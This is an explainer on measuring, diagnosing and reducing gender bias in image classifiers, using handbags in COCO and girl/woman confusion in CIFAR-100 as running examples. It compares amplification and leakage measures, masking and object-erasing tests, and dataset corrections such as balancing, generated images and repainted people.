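Here is an invented test with 1,000 pictures, assuming that the training data have the same proportions:

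| Gender to object | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 200 | 800 |
| Pictures with a handbag | 60 (30%) | 40 (5%) |
| Pictures in which the model reports one | 70 (35%) | 32 (4%) |
| Δ | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| y | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to the sum | +0.05 | +0.01 |

For women, y is 1 because 60 of the 1,000 pictures, or 0.06, show a woman with a handbag, which is more than the product, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The amplification from gender to object is (0.05 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.03.

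Amplification in the other direction, from object to gender, depends only on the 100 pictures with handbags. They show 60 women and 40 men, and the model predicts "woman" for 68 and "man" for 32. Δ is +0.08 for women and −0.08 for men. The sign for men is then reversed, so both contribute +0.08, and the amplification is also 0.08.

The 0.08 does not show a stronger effect than the 0.03, because the 0.03 is an average change in the share of all pictures of women or men, while the 0.08 is a change in the share of pictures with handbags, a much smaller set. Wang and Russakovsky advise comparing values only within one direction and one dataset. The measure does fix the uneven scoring of the two handbag models, since both now get 0.1 in the gender-to-object direction.

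A model that doesn't output gender has no amplification from object to gender, so only the other direction needs testing.

### What happens when the person is hidden

To check that the two directions behave differently, Wang and Russakovsky trained VGG16, an older type of network, to predict gender and 66 objects from original COCO pictures, from pictures with a noisy mask over the people, and from pictures with a full mask over them. They ran each condition five times, and the table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

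| | Original | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 score | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 |
| Gender to object | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 |
| Object to gender | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

The 2017 score nearly doubles as people are masked out of the images. Masking reduced gender's influence on the predicted objects, as one would expect when the person is hidden. But the network still had to predict a gender, so it relied more on the objects, and its gender predictions became more stereotyped. The 2017 score rises because of this second effect and can't show the first. A developer who masked people to stop a network from predicting nonexistent handbags for women might therefore wrongly conclude that the masks had made that problem worse. The difference between the noisy and full masks is small enough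 to be chance.

The results for single objects are more useful for the running example. These are in percentage points:

| | Gender to object, original | Gender to object, full mask | Object to gender, original | Object to gender, full mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbag | 0.44 ± 0.14 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 7.88 ± 0.67 | 2.96 ± 3.03 |
| Keyboard | 0.01 ± 0.08 | 0.02 ± 0.08 | 1.64 ± 3.40 | 31.15 ± 6.74 |
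| Skis | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.23 ± 0.10 | 0.24 ± 2.13 | −7.50 ± 1.76 |

On the original pictures, the network exaggerated the link between handbags and gender in both directions. Although small, the 0.44 could be a sizable share of all the handbags the network reported, because most pictures contain no handbag. Masking the person made a keyboard a strong cue for gender but made a handbag a weaker one, perhaps because the mask also covers a bag on the person's shoulder.

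There was no clear amplification from skis to gender on the original pictures, although Zhong and colleagues measured a 25-point confusion disparity for skis in a different network. A single network could also produce both results. If it mislabels equal numbers of women and men on skis, the overall share of men stays the same and amplification is zero.

Wang and Russakovsky also warn that amplification varies a good deal between training runs, even when accuracy hardly changes. They surveyed 48 fairness papers and found that 25 gave a fairness score without error bars.

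### Guessing gender from the list of objects

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues instead trained a second model, which they call an attacker, to guess a person's gender from only the objects in a picture. Hirota and colleagues later did the same. Leakage is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. The tests had equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would give 50%.

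They measured leakage in three ways:

- For dataset leakage, the attacker gets the true object labels. On COCO, it was right 67.72% of the time.
- For model leakage, the attacker gets the classifier's predictions. It was right 70.46% of the time.
- For accuracy-adjusted leakage, the attacker gets the true labels after the researchers have flipped some at random, so that they are as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions. It was right 60.53% of the time.

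Amplification is the difference between the last two:

leakage amplification = model leakage − accuracy-adjusted leakage = 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 points

Subtracting the dataset leakage of 67.72% instead would give only 2.74 points, but that comparison ignores the effect of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier, a ResNet-50, had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 53.75 out of 100. Random mistakes make gender harder to guess. For example, if a classifier misses half of all handbags regardless of who carries them, its handbag label becomes a weaker clue. Random mistakes that produced the same F1 score should have reduced leakage to 60.53%, but the ResNet-50's predictions revealed more about gender than the true labels did. Its mistakes may therefore have correlated with gender, as they would if it falsely detected handbags beside women and missed real ones beside men.

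The figure of 9.93 points may be too high for two reasons. First, real mistakes aren't random even in an unbiased model. If a classifier mistakes a fork for a knife, the attacker can still tell that the picture probably shows a kitchen. Second, the attacker for the classifier received raw scores, while the attacker for the dataset received only yes-or-no labels. A handbag score of 0.4 is more informative than the label "no handbag".

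The attacker's design mattered less. Model leakage ranged from 68.54% to 71.03% across attackers with different sizes and amounts of training data. These figures are lower bounds, since a better attacker might guess gender correctly more often.

Wang and colleagues also tested a model that predicted gender along with the objects, and its amplification was higher, at 12.85 points. Leaving gender out of the predictions may therefore reduce amplification, but it doesn't eliminate it. Balancing the training data hardly changed the amplification.

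Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, applied this measure to 200 activities from imSitu. Amplification was 7.12 points when CLIP chose an activity without further training, and 8.68 points for a network trained on CLIP's image features. The 7.12 points don't show that CLIP exaggerated the associations in its own training data, because the comparison is with imSitu's labels rather than with the data CLIP learned from.

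### Combinations of objects

Most COCO pictures contain several objects, and a combination can lean toward a different gender than its parts. In imSitu, unloading and being indoors each go more with men. Unloading something indoors goes more with women, who often appear with laundry or dishes. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang therefore extended the 2017 score in *Men Also Do Laundry*:

multi-attribute amplification = Σ |score in predictions − score in training data| ÷ number of combinations

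The combinations include single objects, and as in the 2017 score, a change counts only for the gender whose training score is above 0.5. The vertical bars make every change positive, so increases and decreases can't cancel out. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang also report the variance of the changes to show whether a few combinations account for most of the change. They extended the directional measure in the same way.

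An experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, with some corner pixels turned white, showed why combinations of attributes need to be measured too. Each white corner appeared equally often with two groups of digits, but one pair of white corners appeared with one of the groups 80% of the time. In the model's predictions, this rose to 92%. The measures for single attributes came out as zero because they were calculated for each corner separately.

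For an unrepaired ResNet-50 on COCO, the results in percentage points were:

| | Single objects | With combinations and absolute changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 score | −0.6 | 14.5 |
| Object to gender | 2.2 | 12.5 |
| Gender to object | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The first row goes from a slight reduction in bias to a large amplification, partly because of the combinations and partly because of the absolute changes. In a test on balanced data, using absolute changes raised the 2017 score from −1.9 to 5.5, and adding combinations then raised it to 21.9.

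Absolute changes also make the result hard to interpret. One of the largest contributions on COCO came from pictures with a bench, a dog and a cup, where the score changed by 100 points. That is possible only if all the training pictures with this combination showed one gender and all the predictions had the other. The model therefore reversed the association instead of exaggerating it, probably in very few pictures. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang accept that their measure treats strengthening and weakening an association alike. They argue that weakening one can also do harm, for example if a model overlooks women who are typing, and they suggest reporting the signed changes next to the absolute ones.

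### Comparing how well gender and objects predict each other

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, combined attackers with the idea of two directions. DPA stands for directional predictability amplification. To measure the influence of objects on gender, a tester trains one attacker to guess the true gender from the true objects, and another to guess the model's predicted gender from the same objects. If D is how well the first attacker does and M is how well the second does, then:

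DPA = (M − D) ÷ (M + D)

To measure the influence of gender on objects, the attackers guess the true objects and the predicted objects from the true gender. As with leakage, the tester first flips some true labels at random so that their accuracy matches the model's.

DPA always lies between −1 and 1, and the same increase in bias gives a smaller value when the data were more biased to begin with. An increase from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a DPA of 0.2, while an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.03. Tokas and colleagues consider this an advantage because they think a given increase is worse when the data are nearly unbiased.

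They repeated the masking experiment with a newer type of network, a vision transformer, and 12 COCO objects. To check the measures, they used a separate method to estimate how much the gender prediction depended on pixels outside the person. These are the results from object to gender, except for leakage, which has no direction:

| | No mask | Part of the body | Whole body | Whole box around the person |
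|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on other pixels | 38% | 43% | 45% | 52% |
| DPA | −0.015 | 0.137 | 0.602 | 0.809 |
| Wang and Russakovsky's measure | −0.023 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.060 |
| Multi-attribute amplification | 0.151 | 0.118 | 0.361 | 0.561 |
| Leakage amplification | 0.037 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.027 |

DPA rises at every step, but so does Wang and Russakovsky's simpler measure. DPA's clearest advantage is on balanced data, where the simpler measure is always zero.

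DPA is less convincing for comparing different networks. VGG16's estimated dependence on pixels outside the person was 62% to 80%, higher than the vision transformer's, yet its DPA never exceeded 0.024. The pixel estimates may not be comparable between networks, but a DPA of 0.8 clearly doesn't mean the same thing for every network.

For handbags, Wang and Russakovsky's measure is a better choice than DPA. Tokas and colleagues recommend it where equal counts are unrealistic, as in hiring, where most applicants are rejected. The same applies to handbags, because most pictures don't contain one. DPA also gives one overall result for all genders and objects, so it can't isolate the association between women and handbags.

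### Which measure answers which question

| Measure | Question it answers | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 score, Zhao and colleagues | Is an object's split between women and men more uneven in the predictions than in the data? | Whether gender affected the object or the object affected gender |
| Gender to object, Wang and Russakovsky | Does the model report an object more often for the gender it usually goes with? | Which of the reported objects are real |
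| Object to gender, Wang and Russakovsky | Does an object push the predicted gender toward the one it usually goes with? | Which people get the wrong gender |
| Leakage amplification, Wang and colleagues | Do the predicted objects reveal gender more than random mistakes would allow? | Which objects are responsible |
| Multi-attribute amplification, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang | How much do associations change, including those with combinations of objects? | Whether the associations got stronger or weaker |
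| DPA, Tokas and colleagues | Does gender predict the model's objects, or do objects predict its gender labels, better than in the data? | What happens with a particular object |

These measures suit fixed lists of labels. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, developed a separate measure for captions, where the wording matters too.

None of the measures can replace separate error rates for women and men. Suppose 60 of 200 women in a test have handbags. A model detects 30 of those handbags and reports another 30 for women who have none. It makes no mistakes about men or about anyone's gender. Because it reports 60 handbags for women, the same number as in the data, the 2017 score and both of Wang and Russakovsky's values are zero. Yet it misses half of the women's handbags and reports one for 21% of the women who have none.

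Low amplification can also occur alongside unequal error rates outside image recognition. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. COMPAS showed almost no amplification, but its false positive rates for two racial groups differed widely.

Tong and colleagues argue that amplification is better evidence of systematic bias than gaps in accuracy or false positive rates, because it reflects what the model has learned rather than how often it is right. They have a point about patterns spread over many objects, since an attacker that uses all the objects together may detect a pattern even when each gap is too small to measure reliably. Wang and Russakovsky add that a gap in accuracy can look the same whether a model reports too many or too few objects for women. But true and false positive rates for each gender distinguish the two,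 and they also show how many people are affected. A tester who finds 9.93 points of leakage amplification still needs those rates to learn whether the model reports handbags for women who don't have them.

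## Finding out why the labels are confused

A classifier's "handbag" prediction for a picture of a woman can be counted as an error for several reasons. The woman may be carrying a camera case that looks like a handbag, or the classifier may have learned that handbags usually appear with women. It may be responding to something nobody labeled, such as her dress, her pose or the street behind her. Or the handbag may be real and the test set's label wrong. The right fix depends on the cause. New training pictures of women without handbags may weaken a learned association, but they won't correct a bad label in the test set.

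Bad labels are the quickest cause to rule out because a tester only has to look at the images counted as errors, whereas ruling out the other causes takes experiments.

### Girls and women in tiny pictures

Fröhlich and colleagues used a method they call GRAPHIC to study the confusion between the labels "girl" and "woman". For each of several stages inside a trained network, they trained a simple classifier to guess the network's final label from that stage's output. They then drew each classifier's confusion matrix as a diagram, with a point for every class and arrows from the true class to the wrong label. An algorithm grouped the classes that the network confused most. Baby, boy, girl, man and woman ended up in one group, with strong links between them.

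"Girl" was among the five classes with the most errors in both networks tested, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. When two such different networks fail on the same class, the cause is more likely to be the pictures or labels than the design of either network.

The study's 31 participants often called girls women but seldom called women girls. Blurry pictures and vague age boundaries are therefore a better explanation when the network mistakes girls for women than when it mistakes women for girls. Some of the pictures are almost impossible to make out. For one picture of a boy, 42% of the participants gave the right label the first time and 61% the second time, and 71% changed their answer. Participants found at most two accidental answers per 100 in their own responses, so carelessness explains little of this inconsistency.

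Sharper pictures would solve only part of the problem, because there is no clear age at which a girl becomes a woman. Two annotators could agree that somebody is 17 and still choose different labels. To separate the effect of low resolution from that of unclear labels, a tester can ask several people to label large photographs and then the same photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. If they agree on the large version but not on the small one, the resolution is too low. If they disagree on both, the boundary between the labels is unclear. If they agree with each other but not with the dataset, the dataset's label is probably wrong.

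### Swimwear, leaf color and other unlabeled cues

Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that swimwear may explain why some women were labeled as girls. Many of the women pictured in CIFAR-100 are wearing bikinis. If the network learned to treat a bikini as the main sign of a woman, it might label a fully clothed woman "girl". The study didn't test this hypothesis.

A simple test would be to sort the 100 test pictures of women by clothing. Suppose 30 show swimwear, and the network labels 2 of those 30 (7%) "girl" but 19 of the other 70 (27%). That would fit the hypothesis. But women in swimwear may also stand differently or fill more of the picture, so the tester would still have to change only the clothing in a picture.

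Fröhlich and colleagues ran that kind of test on trees. Maples in CIFAR-100 often have red or yellow leaves, and oaks are mostly green. The researchers recolored the leaves in five pictures of each. When they turned three autumn maples green, the network's prediction changed from maple to oak for two of them and to willow for the third. When they recolored the five oaks, the prediction changed to maple for two, and the maple score rose for the other three. Ten pictures is a very small sample, but the scores moved in the expected direction every time.

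The direction of a confusion can also hint at its cause. In an early stage of the ResNet-50, GRAPHIC showed flatfish labeled as men but no men labeled as flatfish, because many of the flatfish pictures show an angler holding up the catch. If two classes only looked alike, the errors would probably go both ways, so a one-way confusion is a good reason to check whether the pictures contain something else.

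### How a person becomes evidence for a handbag

A network can become more accurate by using a person's gender as evidence for an object. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures of women and 40 of 1,000 pictures of men include handbags. The only visible sign of a handbag is a blurry brown shape, which appears in 60% of the pictures with a handbag and 10% of those without one.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
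| Pictures with the brown shape | 200 | 120 |
| Real handbags among them | 120 (60%) | 24 (20%) |
| More accurate answer | Handbag | No handbag |

Only 144 of the 320 shapes, or 45%, are handbags, so a network that ignores gender is most accurate if it never reports one. It then misses all 240 handbags and is right 88% of the time. A network that reports a handbag whenever the shape appears with a woman is right 90% of the time, and training rewards that improvement. But all 80 of its false reports of handbags are in pictures of women, and it misses every handbag in the pictures of men.

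Tian and colleagues measured how often labels go together in COCO's training data with a coincidence score:

coincidence (a, b) = ½ × [P(a and b | a) + P(a and b | b)]

If a dataset has 6,000 pictures of women, 1,500 of handbags and 1,200 of both, the score is the average of 20% and 80%, or 0.5. The rank correlation of 0.96 that Tian and colleagues found, mentioned earlier, is between this score and DeepInspect's distance between labels.

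In the exceptions, such as toilet and sink or cup and chair, each object also appeared often enough without the other. A tester can therefore start by counting the training pictures that show a handbag without a woman and a woman without a handbag. If either count is very low, the network has had few examples to learn the difference from. A high coincidence score is only a warning, because DeepInspect's distance matched the network's actual confusion much less closely.

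### Handbags with and without people

In *Don’t Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) tested how much a ResNet-50 relies on an object's usual companions to recognize it. They found that the model's average score for handbags was 1.81 times as high in pictures with a person as in pictures without one. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, repeated the experiment with their own code and got a ratio of 2.25.

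The original study also reports average precision, where the difference looks enormous:

| | With a person | Without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Test pictures of handbags | 2,035 | 209 |
| Average precision for handbags | 0.428 | 0.038 |
| Test pictures of skis | 984 | 9 |
| Average precision for skis | 0.915 | 0.028 |

Much of this difference could come from the design of the test. As Kim and colleagues explain, the test pools each group of handbag pictures with all 38,260 test pictures that have no handbag. Handbag pictures make up 5% of the pool for handbags with a person and 0.5% of the pool for handbags without one. Suppose a model finds half the handbags in both groups and falsely reports one in 1% of the other pictures. Its precision would be 73% with a person and 21% without, even though people had no effect on the share of handbags it found. The result for skis without a person depends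 on nine pictures.

The ratio of average scores is better evidence, because it uses only pictures that contain the object. But a bag on a crowded luggage rack may be harder to see than one on a shoulder, which could also lower its score. Since the companion is a person of any gender, neither figure shows whether the network responds more to women than to men. To find that out, the tester would have to divide the pictures that include people by gender.

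### Changing one part of a picture

A more direct test is to change one part of a picture and compare the model's answers before and after. Suppose a model reports a handbag in a picture of a woman who has none. The tester covers her with a plain box and runs the model again. If it still reports a handbag, the cause is elsewhere in the picture. If it doesn't, the cause is in the area the box covered, and smaller boxes over her face, her dress or her hands can narrow it down.

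A false label may depend on more than one part of the image. In the example with the brown shape, the network predicts a handbag only when both the shape and the woman are visible, so covering either one removes the error. A tester who covered only the shape would blame visual similarity, and one who covered only the woman would blame co-occurrence.

In the opposite test, the tester takes a photo of a woman with a handbag and erases only the handbag. If the model still labels the image "handbag", it must be relying on the woman or the setting.

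Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, ran tests like these on COCO, using a second network to fill each erased area with plausible background. For each object, they made one version of the picture without it and several that kept it but removed one other object. A classifier that relies on the object itself should give that object its lowest score in the version without it. Their classifier failed this test in 34% of cases. For computer mice, it failed in over 90%, despite an average precision of 0.88 for mice on unedited pictures.

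In one picture, the keyboard's raw score was 4.67 after researchers erased it, but only 1.99 when they kept it and erased the monitors. The classifier also reported skateboards and frisbees that they had erased, apparently because a person was still in the picture. Handbags are at risk of the same error, since at least 90% of the handbag pictures in COCO also show a person.

Cropping a picture to the handbag removes all the surroundings, but the result is easy to misread, since a model may miss an isolated handbag simply because it is small. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested how well ten recent vision networks could retrieve objects with and without their surroundings. Without the surroundings, the networks kept only 4% to 33% of their performance on the smallest third of the objects, compared with 47% to 98% on the largest third. This evidence is indirect, because the tests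 used image search rather than classification.

To test whether gender affects the model's output, the tester can replace the woman with a man and keep the bag, the pose and the background. If the model detects the bag with the woman but not with the man, something about the person's appearance affects the output. Repeating this with many pictures shows whether the difference is consistent.

All of these edits can leave artifacts, traces of the editing that affect the model. A black box is unlike anything in the training data, and a bag may hang in midair once its owner is removed. Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that filled less than 30% of the picture, because their method worked poorly on larger gaps. A good control is to make an equally large edit where it shouldn't matter. If covering a patch of wall also removes the false "handbag" label, the editing is probably responsible.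 When the tester swaps a woman for a man, the control is to swap her for another woman.

Unedited photographs avoid the problem. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) uses a hand-checked set of COCO pictures, of which 14 show a surfboard alone, 23 show one with a man and 16 show one with a woman. The set is small, so an error rate measured on 16 pictures can have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The pictures also differ in other ways besides the person.

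### Why gender cues are so hard to remove

If the person's appearance causes false handbag labels, an obvious fix to try is hiding it. Meister tested how much information about gender would remain. A ResNet-50 learned to tell COCO pictures of women from pictures of men while seeing only part of each picture, and simpler models did the same from a list of objects or the average color. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen picture of a woman higher for "female" than a randomly chosen picture of a man. Guessing gives 50%.

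| What the model could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person without the background | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person's exact shape blacked out | 79.6% |
| List of the labeled objects | 75.4% |
| Person's outline only | 74.8% |
| Background, with a box over the person | 70.8% |
| Size and position of the box only | 58.0% |
| Average color of the picture | 58.0% |

The last result is weak, but it is surprising because it uses only three numbers per picture. Meister suggests that it arises because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. Women fill 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. The table also shows testers that covering a person along their outline reveals more than covering them with a box, because the outline shows hair, clothing and pose.

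Shrinking the pictures left color as the main cue. At 28 by 28 pixels, the AUC was 61.9% in color and 51.9% in grayscale. CIFAR-100 pictures are close to that size, although people usually fill more of the frame in them. A tester could train and test a network on grayscale copies to see whether color contributes to the confusion between girls and women.

Meister also examined an automatic method that learns which pixels to remove to hide gender. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% were in the background rather than on people, and it masked about a fifth of the background on average. It can therefore remove the objects that the classifier is supposed to find. Handbags, for example, were among the ten objects that best predicted "female", so removing every gender cue would mean removing them.

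This is a strong argument against trying to make pictures completely free of gender cues. It is a weaker argument against hiding one cue, such as dresses, if tests show that the cue causes false handbag labels, because a network trained to find gender will use any cue that helps, while a handbag classifier may ignore most of them. Meister therefore makes no causal claims, and recommends accepting that the cues exist and checking error rates separately for each gender and, where relevant, each type of scene.

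### From test result to likely cause

Several causes can act together, so more than one row may apply to the same error.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Have several people check the pictures behind the errors | They agree with the model | Wrong label |
| Have them label photographs at full size and at 32 by 32 pixels | They disagree at both sizes | Ambiguous label, such as "girl" for a 17-year-old |
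| Have them label photographs at full size and at 32 by 32 pixels | They agree only at full size | Visual similarity caused by low resolution |
| Change a woman's clothing and nothing else | The model switches between "woman" and "girl" | Clothing as an unlabeled cue |
| Cover the woman in a picture with a false handbag | The model still reports a handbag | Background cue or a bag-like object elsewhere |
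| Cover the woman, then only the bag-like object she holds | Either cover gets rid of the false handbag | Visual similarity combined with co-occurrence or another cue from the person |
| Erase a real handbag and keep the woman | The model still reports a handbag | Learned co-occurrence or an unlabeled cue |
| Crop the picture to a real handbag | The model misses it | Dependence on the surroundings, which is common for small objects and may have nothing to do with gender |
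| Replace the woman with a man and keep the bag | The model misses the bag, but still finds it after a swap for another woman | Learned association between handbags and women's appearance |
| Make an equally large edit to an irrelevant area | The answer changes just as much | Editing artifact, so the test says little about the cause |

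## Correcting the training data

Once tests show that the training pictures caused an error, a developer can change those pictures and retrain the network. The most direct change is to add pictures in which one of the two confused labels appears without the other.

### Adding pictures that separate two labels

Training data that links handbags with women can be corrected by adding pictures of handbags alone, women without handbags and men with handbags. Suppose 1,200 of 6,000 training pictures of women include a handbag (20%), compared with 150 of 15,000 pictures of men (1%). Adding about 3,560 pictures of men with handbags would raise the men's share to 20%. Lowering the women's share to 1% would take 114,000 more pictures of women without handbags. Pictures of handbags alone change neither share, but they give the network examples of handbags without women.

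Tian and colleagues tested this on a small scale in 2020. They downloaded 105 pictures from Google Images that showed objects from confused pairs in isolation, then retrained a COCO network from scratch on the original and new pictures. Type 2 confusion fell from 0.23 to 0.16 for baseball bat and baseball glove, and from 0.14 to 0.10 for refrigerator and oven. They did not test a pair involving gender.

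Those are large drops for 105 new pictures in a training set of roughly 80,000. Tian and colleagues call the results preliminary and report no control network retrained without the new pictures, so some of the improvement may be ordinary variation between training runs. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* gives better evidence that the mix of pictures matters. In one experiment, raising the share of training pictures that showed an object without what usually appears beside it, while keeping the total number fixed, improved every method compared.

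### Generating the rare pictures

COCO has few images of handbags without people, so Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) generated some in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*. They fine-tuned an image generator on each original photograph until it could reproduce the background, then had it generate a handbag in that setting without the person. A second program discarded images that still contained a person.

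Adding 96,000 generated pictures of various objects raised the mean average precision for 20 objects from 24.1% to 29.5% when they appeared without their usual companions, and from 64.8% to 66.4% when they appeared with them. Deleting every training picture in which the object and its companion appeared together takes fewer resources, and it did nearly as well without the companion (28.1%) but worse with it (60.1%).

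Handbags improved much less. Their average precision rose from 2.8% to 3.9% in images without a person and from 41.2% to 43.2% in images with one. The first pair of figures is lower because handbags rarely appear without people, but the ratio of the network's average handbag score with a person to its average score without one also barely changed, from 1.77 to 1.72, with a margin of error of 0.12. This suggests that the network still relied on people about as much as before. The experiment removed people regardless of gender, so it doesn't show whether generated pictures of men with handbags would reduce false reports for women.

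The generated pictures introduced new associations, such as wine glasses with dining tables. In a comparison that added 18,000 pictures per method, those from ordinary text-to-image generators raised the score without companions to 25.0% at best, while those from personalized generators raised it to 27.2%. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to style, because the ordinary generators' pictures show a large object in a simple scene and so look unlike COCO.

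### Balancing women and men by leaving pictures out

A developer who can't add pictures can remove some. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues set a maximum ratio, α, between the numbers of men and women who appear with each object:

1/α < pictures of men with the object ÷ pictures of women with the object < α

If 900 men and 100 women appear with surfboards, α = 2 means keeping just under 200 of the men. But most COCO pictures show several objects, and removing a man with a surfboard and a backpack also changes the balance for backpacks. Wang and colleagues therefore went through the objects one at a time, removing pictures with fewer objects, and repeated this until every object met the limit. They couldn't reach a ratio of exactly 1, so the set they label α = 1 has a limit of 1.08.

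| Training set | Men | Women | Leakage from true labels | Leakage from predictions | Amplification (points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16,225 | 6,601 | 67.72% | 70.46% | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| α = 3 | 10,876 | 6,598 | 62.00% | 67.78% | 10.28 | 52.60 |
| α = 2 | 8,885 | 6,588 | 56.77% | 64.45% | 9.73 | 51.95 |
| α = 1 | 3,078 | 3,078 | 53.15% | 63.22% | 10.37 | 42.89 |

Balancing reduced how much the predictions revealed about gender, with leakage falling from 70.46% to 63.22%. Amplification stayed near 10 points throughout because it is this leakage minus the leakage that random mistakes would produce, and balancing lowered both by about the same amount.

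In the most balanced set, the true labels reveal almost nothing about gender (guessing would give 50%), but the model's predictions still reveal it. Wang and colleagues think the cause is probably unlabeled cues, like the children in their cooking example. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it fits Meister's finding that gender cues appear throughout the image.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret. F1 fell by almost 11 points, but the training set also shrank from 22,826 pictures to 6,156, and a network trained on about a quarter of the pictures would probably do worse whatever their balance. Training on 6,156 pictures picked at random from the original set would separate the two effects, but the study did not include this comparison. The results for the α = 2 set, which kept 15,473 pictures, suggest that balancing itself lowers F1 only slightly, since F1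 fell by just 1.8 points.

### Does a better choice of pictures help?

Agarwal, Muku and colleagues (2021), in *Does Data Repair Lead to Fair Models?*, dispute the claim that balancing fails and blame how Wang and colleagues chose the pictures. Their method also evens out the counts across objects, so that men appear about as often with handbags as with skis. It measures unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the counts divided by their mean. Counts of 90, 100 and 110 give 0.08, while 10, 100 and 190 give 0.73. The method builds the training set one picture at a time, always adding the picture that leaves the counts most even.

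A ResNet-50 trained on their subset had an amplification of 2.3 points, compared with 10.37 for the earlier balanced set, at nearly the same mAP (48.9 and 48.2) and F1 (42.6 and 42.9). Amplification also fell in three other types of network. However, the network that Wang and colleagues trained on all their pictures had an mAP of 58.2, so training on the subset still lowered accuracy considerably.

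Later tests of the method were less favorable. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang found that it reduced mAP on their COCO split from 53.4 to 48.5 and increased multi-attribute amplification from 14.5 to 17.2. They also tried oversampling, which repeats pictures of rare combinations instead of discarding common ones. This reduced accuracy less (to an mAP of 51.5) but left multi-attribute amplification about the same, at 14.0. Balancing every combination of objects isn't realistic, since their 52 objects form 1,326 pairs, not counting larger combinations.

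### Repainting the people

*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to replace the person in each COCO picture while keeping the scene. The generator made 30 versions with a woman and 30 with a man. Filters then picked one of each, favoring versions that matched the caption and preserved the original objects and colors. Because every background appears with both a woman and a man, the surroundings no longer indicate gender, even if nobody labeled what is in them.

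The table gives their results for a ResNet-50. Leakage here is how much more the predictions reveal about gender than the true labels do. The last column shows how unevenly the network predicted "man" and "woman" when the people were masked out, where 1 means it predicted both equally often.

| Training data | mAP | Leakage | Imbalance with people masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
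| Oversampling | 62.6 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Subset chosen by the method of Agarwal and colleagues | 58.3 | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| Original and repainted pictures | 66.9 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| Repainted pictures only | 66.0 | 7.5 | 1.1 |

Training on repainted pictures reduced both kinds of bias with almost no loss of accuracy. Mixing them with the originals helped less than using them alone, mostly in the test with the people masked. Most people in the original set are men, so most of the added pictures show painted-in women, and a network can learn that traces of painting mean "woman". To check for this, Hirota and colleagues repainted one random body part in each test picture. The network trained on the mixture predicted 3.7 men for every woman before this change and 1.5 after it, although the true ratio was 2.3 in both cases. For the network trained only on repainted pictures, the predicted ratio hardly changed,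 from 1.9 to 1.8.

Handbags are a particular problem for this method because the generator may paint over a bag or add one. When crowd workers compared 300 originals with the repainted versions, they judged the held and nearby objects to be similar in 57% of cases with the filters and 9% without them. A repainted picture of a woman may therefore still be labeled as containing a handbag that is no longer there. However, in one of the study's test pictures, the original network and the oversampled one both falsely detected a handbag, while the network trained on repainted pictures did not. Before using the method for handbags, a developer should have people recheck the handbag labels.

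### Fine-tuning on corrected data

Many developers fine-tune a network that someone else trained on a large dataset, using their own pictures. They can't rebalance the large dataset, but they can choose the pictures for fine-tuning.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested the effect of changing the gender balance of fine-tuning data, using pictures of chairs from COCO. In their test set, women were 20% of the people pictured with chairs. After fine-tuning on 5,000 pictures with the same proportion, a network falsely detected chairs 2.4 percentage points more often for men than for women. When the proportion of women in the fine-tuning pictures with chairs was 40%, the gap shrank to 0.2 points and the AUC stayed at 0.84. The equivalent correction for handbags would be to raise the share of men among the pictures with handbags.

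The right proportion has to be found by trial and error. Wang and Russakovsky tried 11 proportions, from 0% to 100%, and the gap on COCO didn't shrink steadily. The best of 11 results is likely to look a little better than it is. Stronger corrections can also reduce accuracy. For bags under the eyes in photos of celebrities' faces, raising the proportion of women from 20% to 30% cut the gap from 46 points to 27 without lowering the AUC (0.88). At 40%, the gap was only 5 points, but the AUC fell to 0.85.

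Fine-tuning on too few pictures can leave the original network's bias in place. In another experiment on the same faces, a network first trained to recognize gender stayed more biased than other networks until it was fine-tuned on about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

*Fairness Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that needs no new gender labels. A face classifier predicts the gender of unlabeled faces, then trains on equal numbers of predicted women and predicted men. This raised its accuracy by 6.53%, to 79.81%, and cut the gap between women and men by 44%. The method would be risky for COCO, because a network that mislabels men with handbags as women would train on those pictures as examples of women, reinforcing the mistake.

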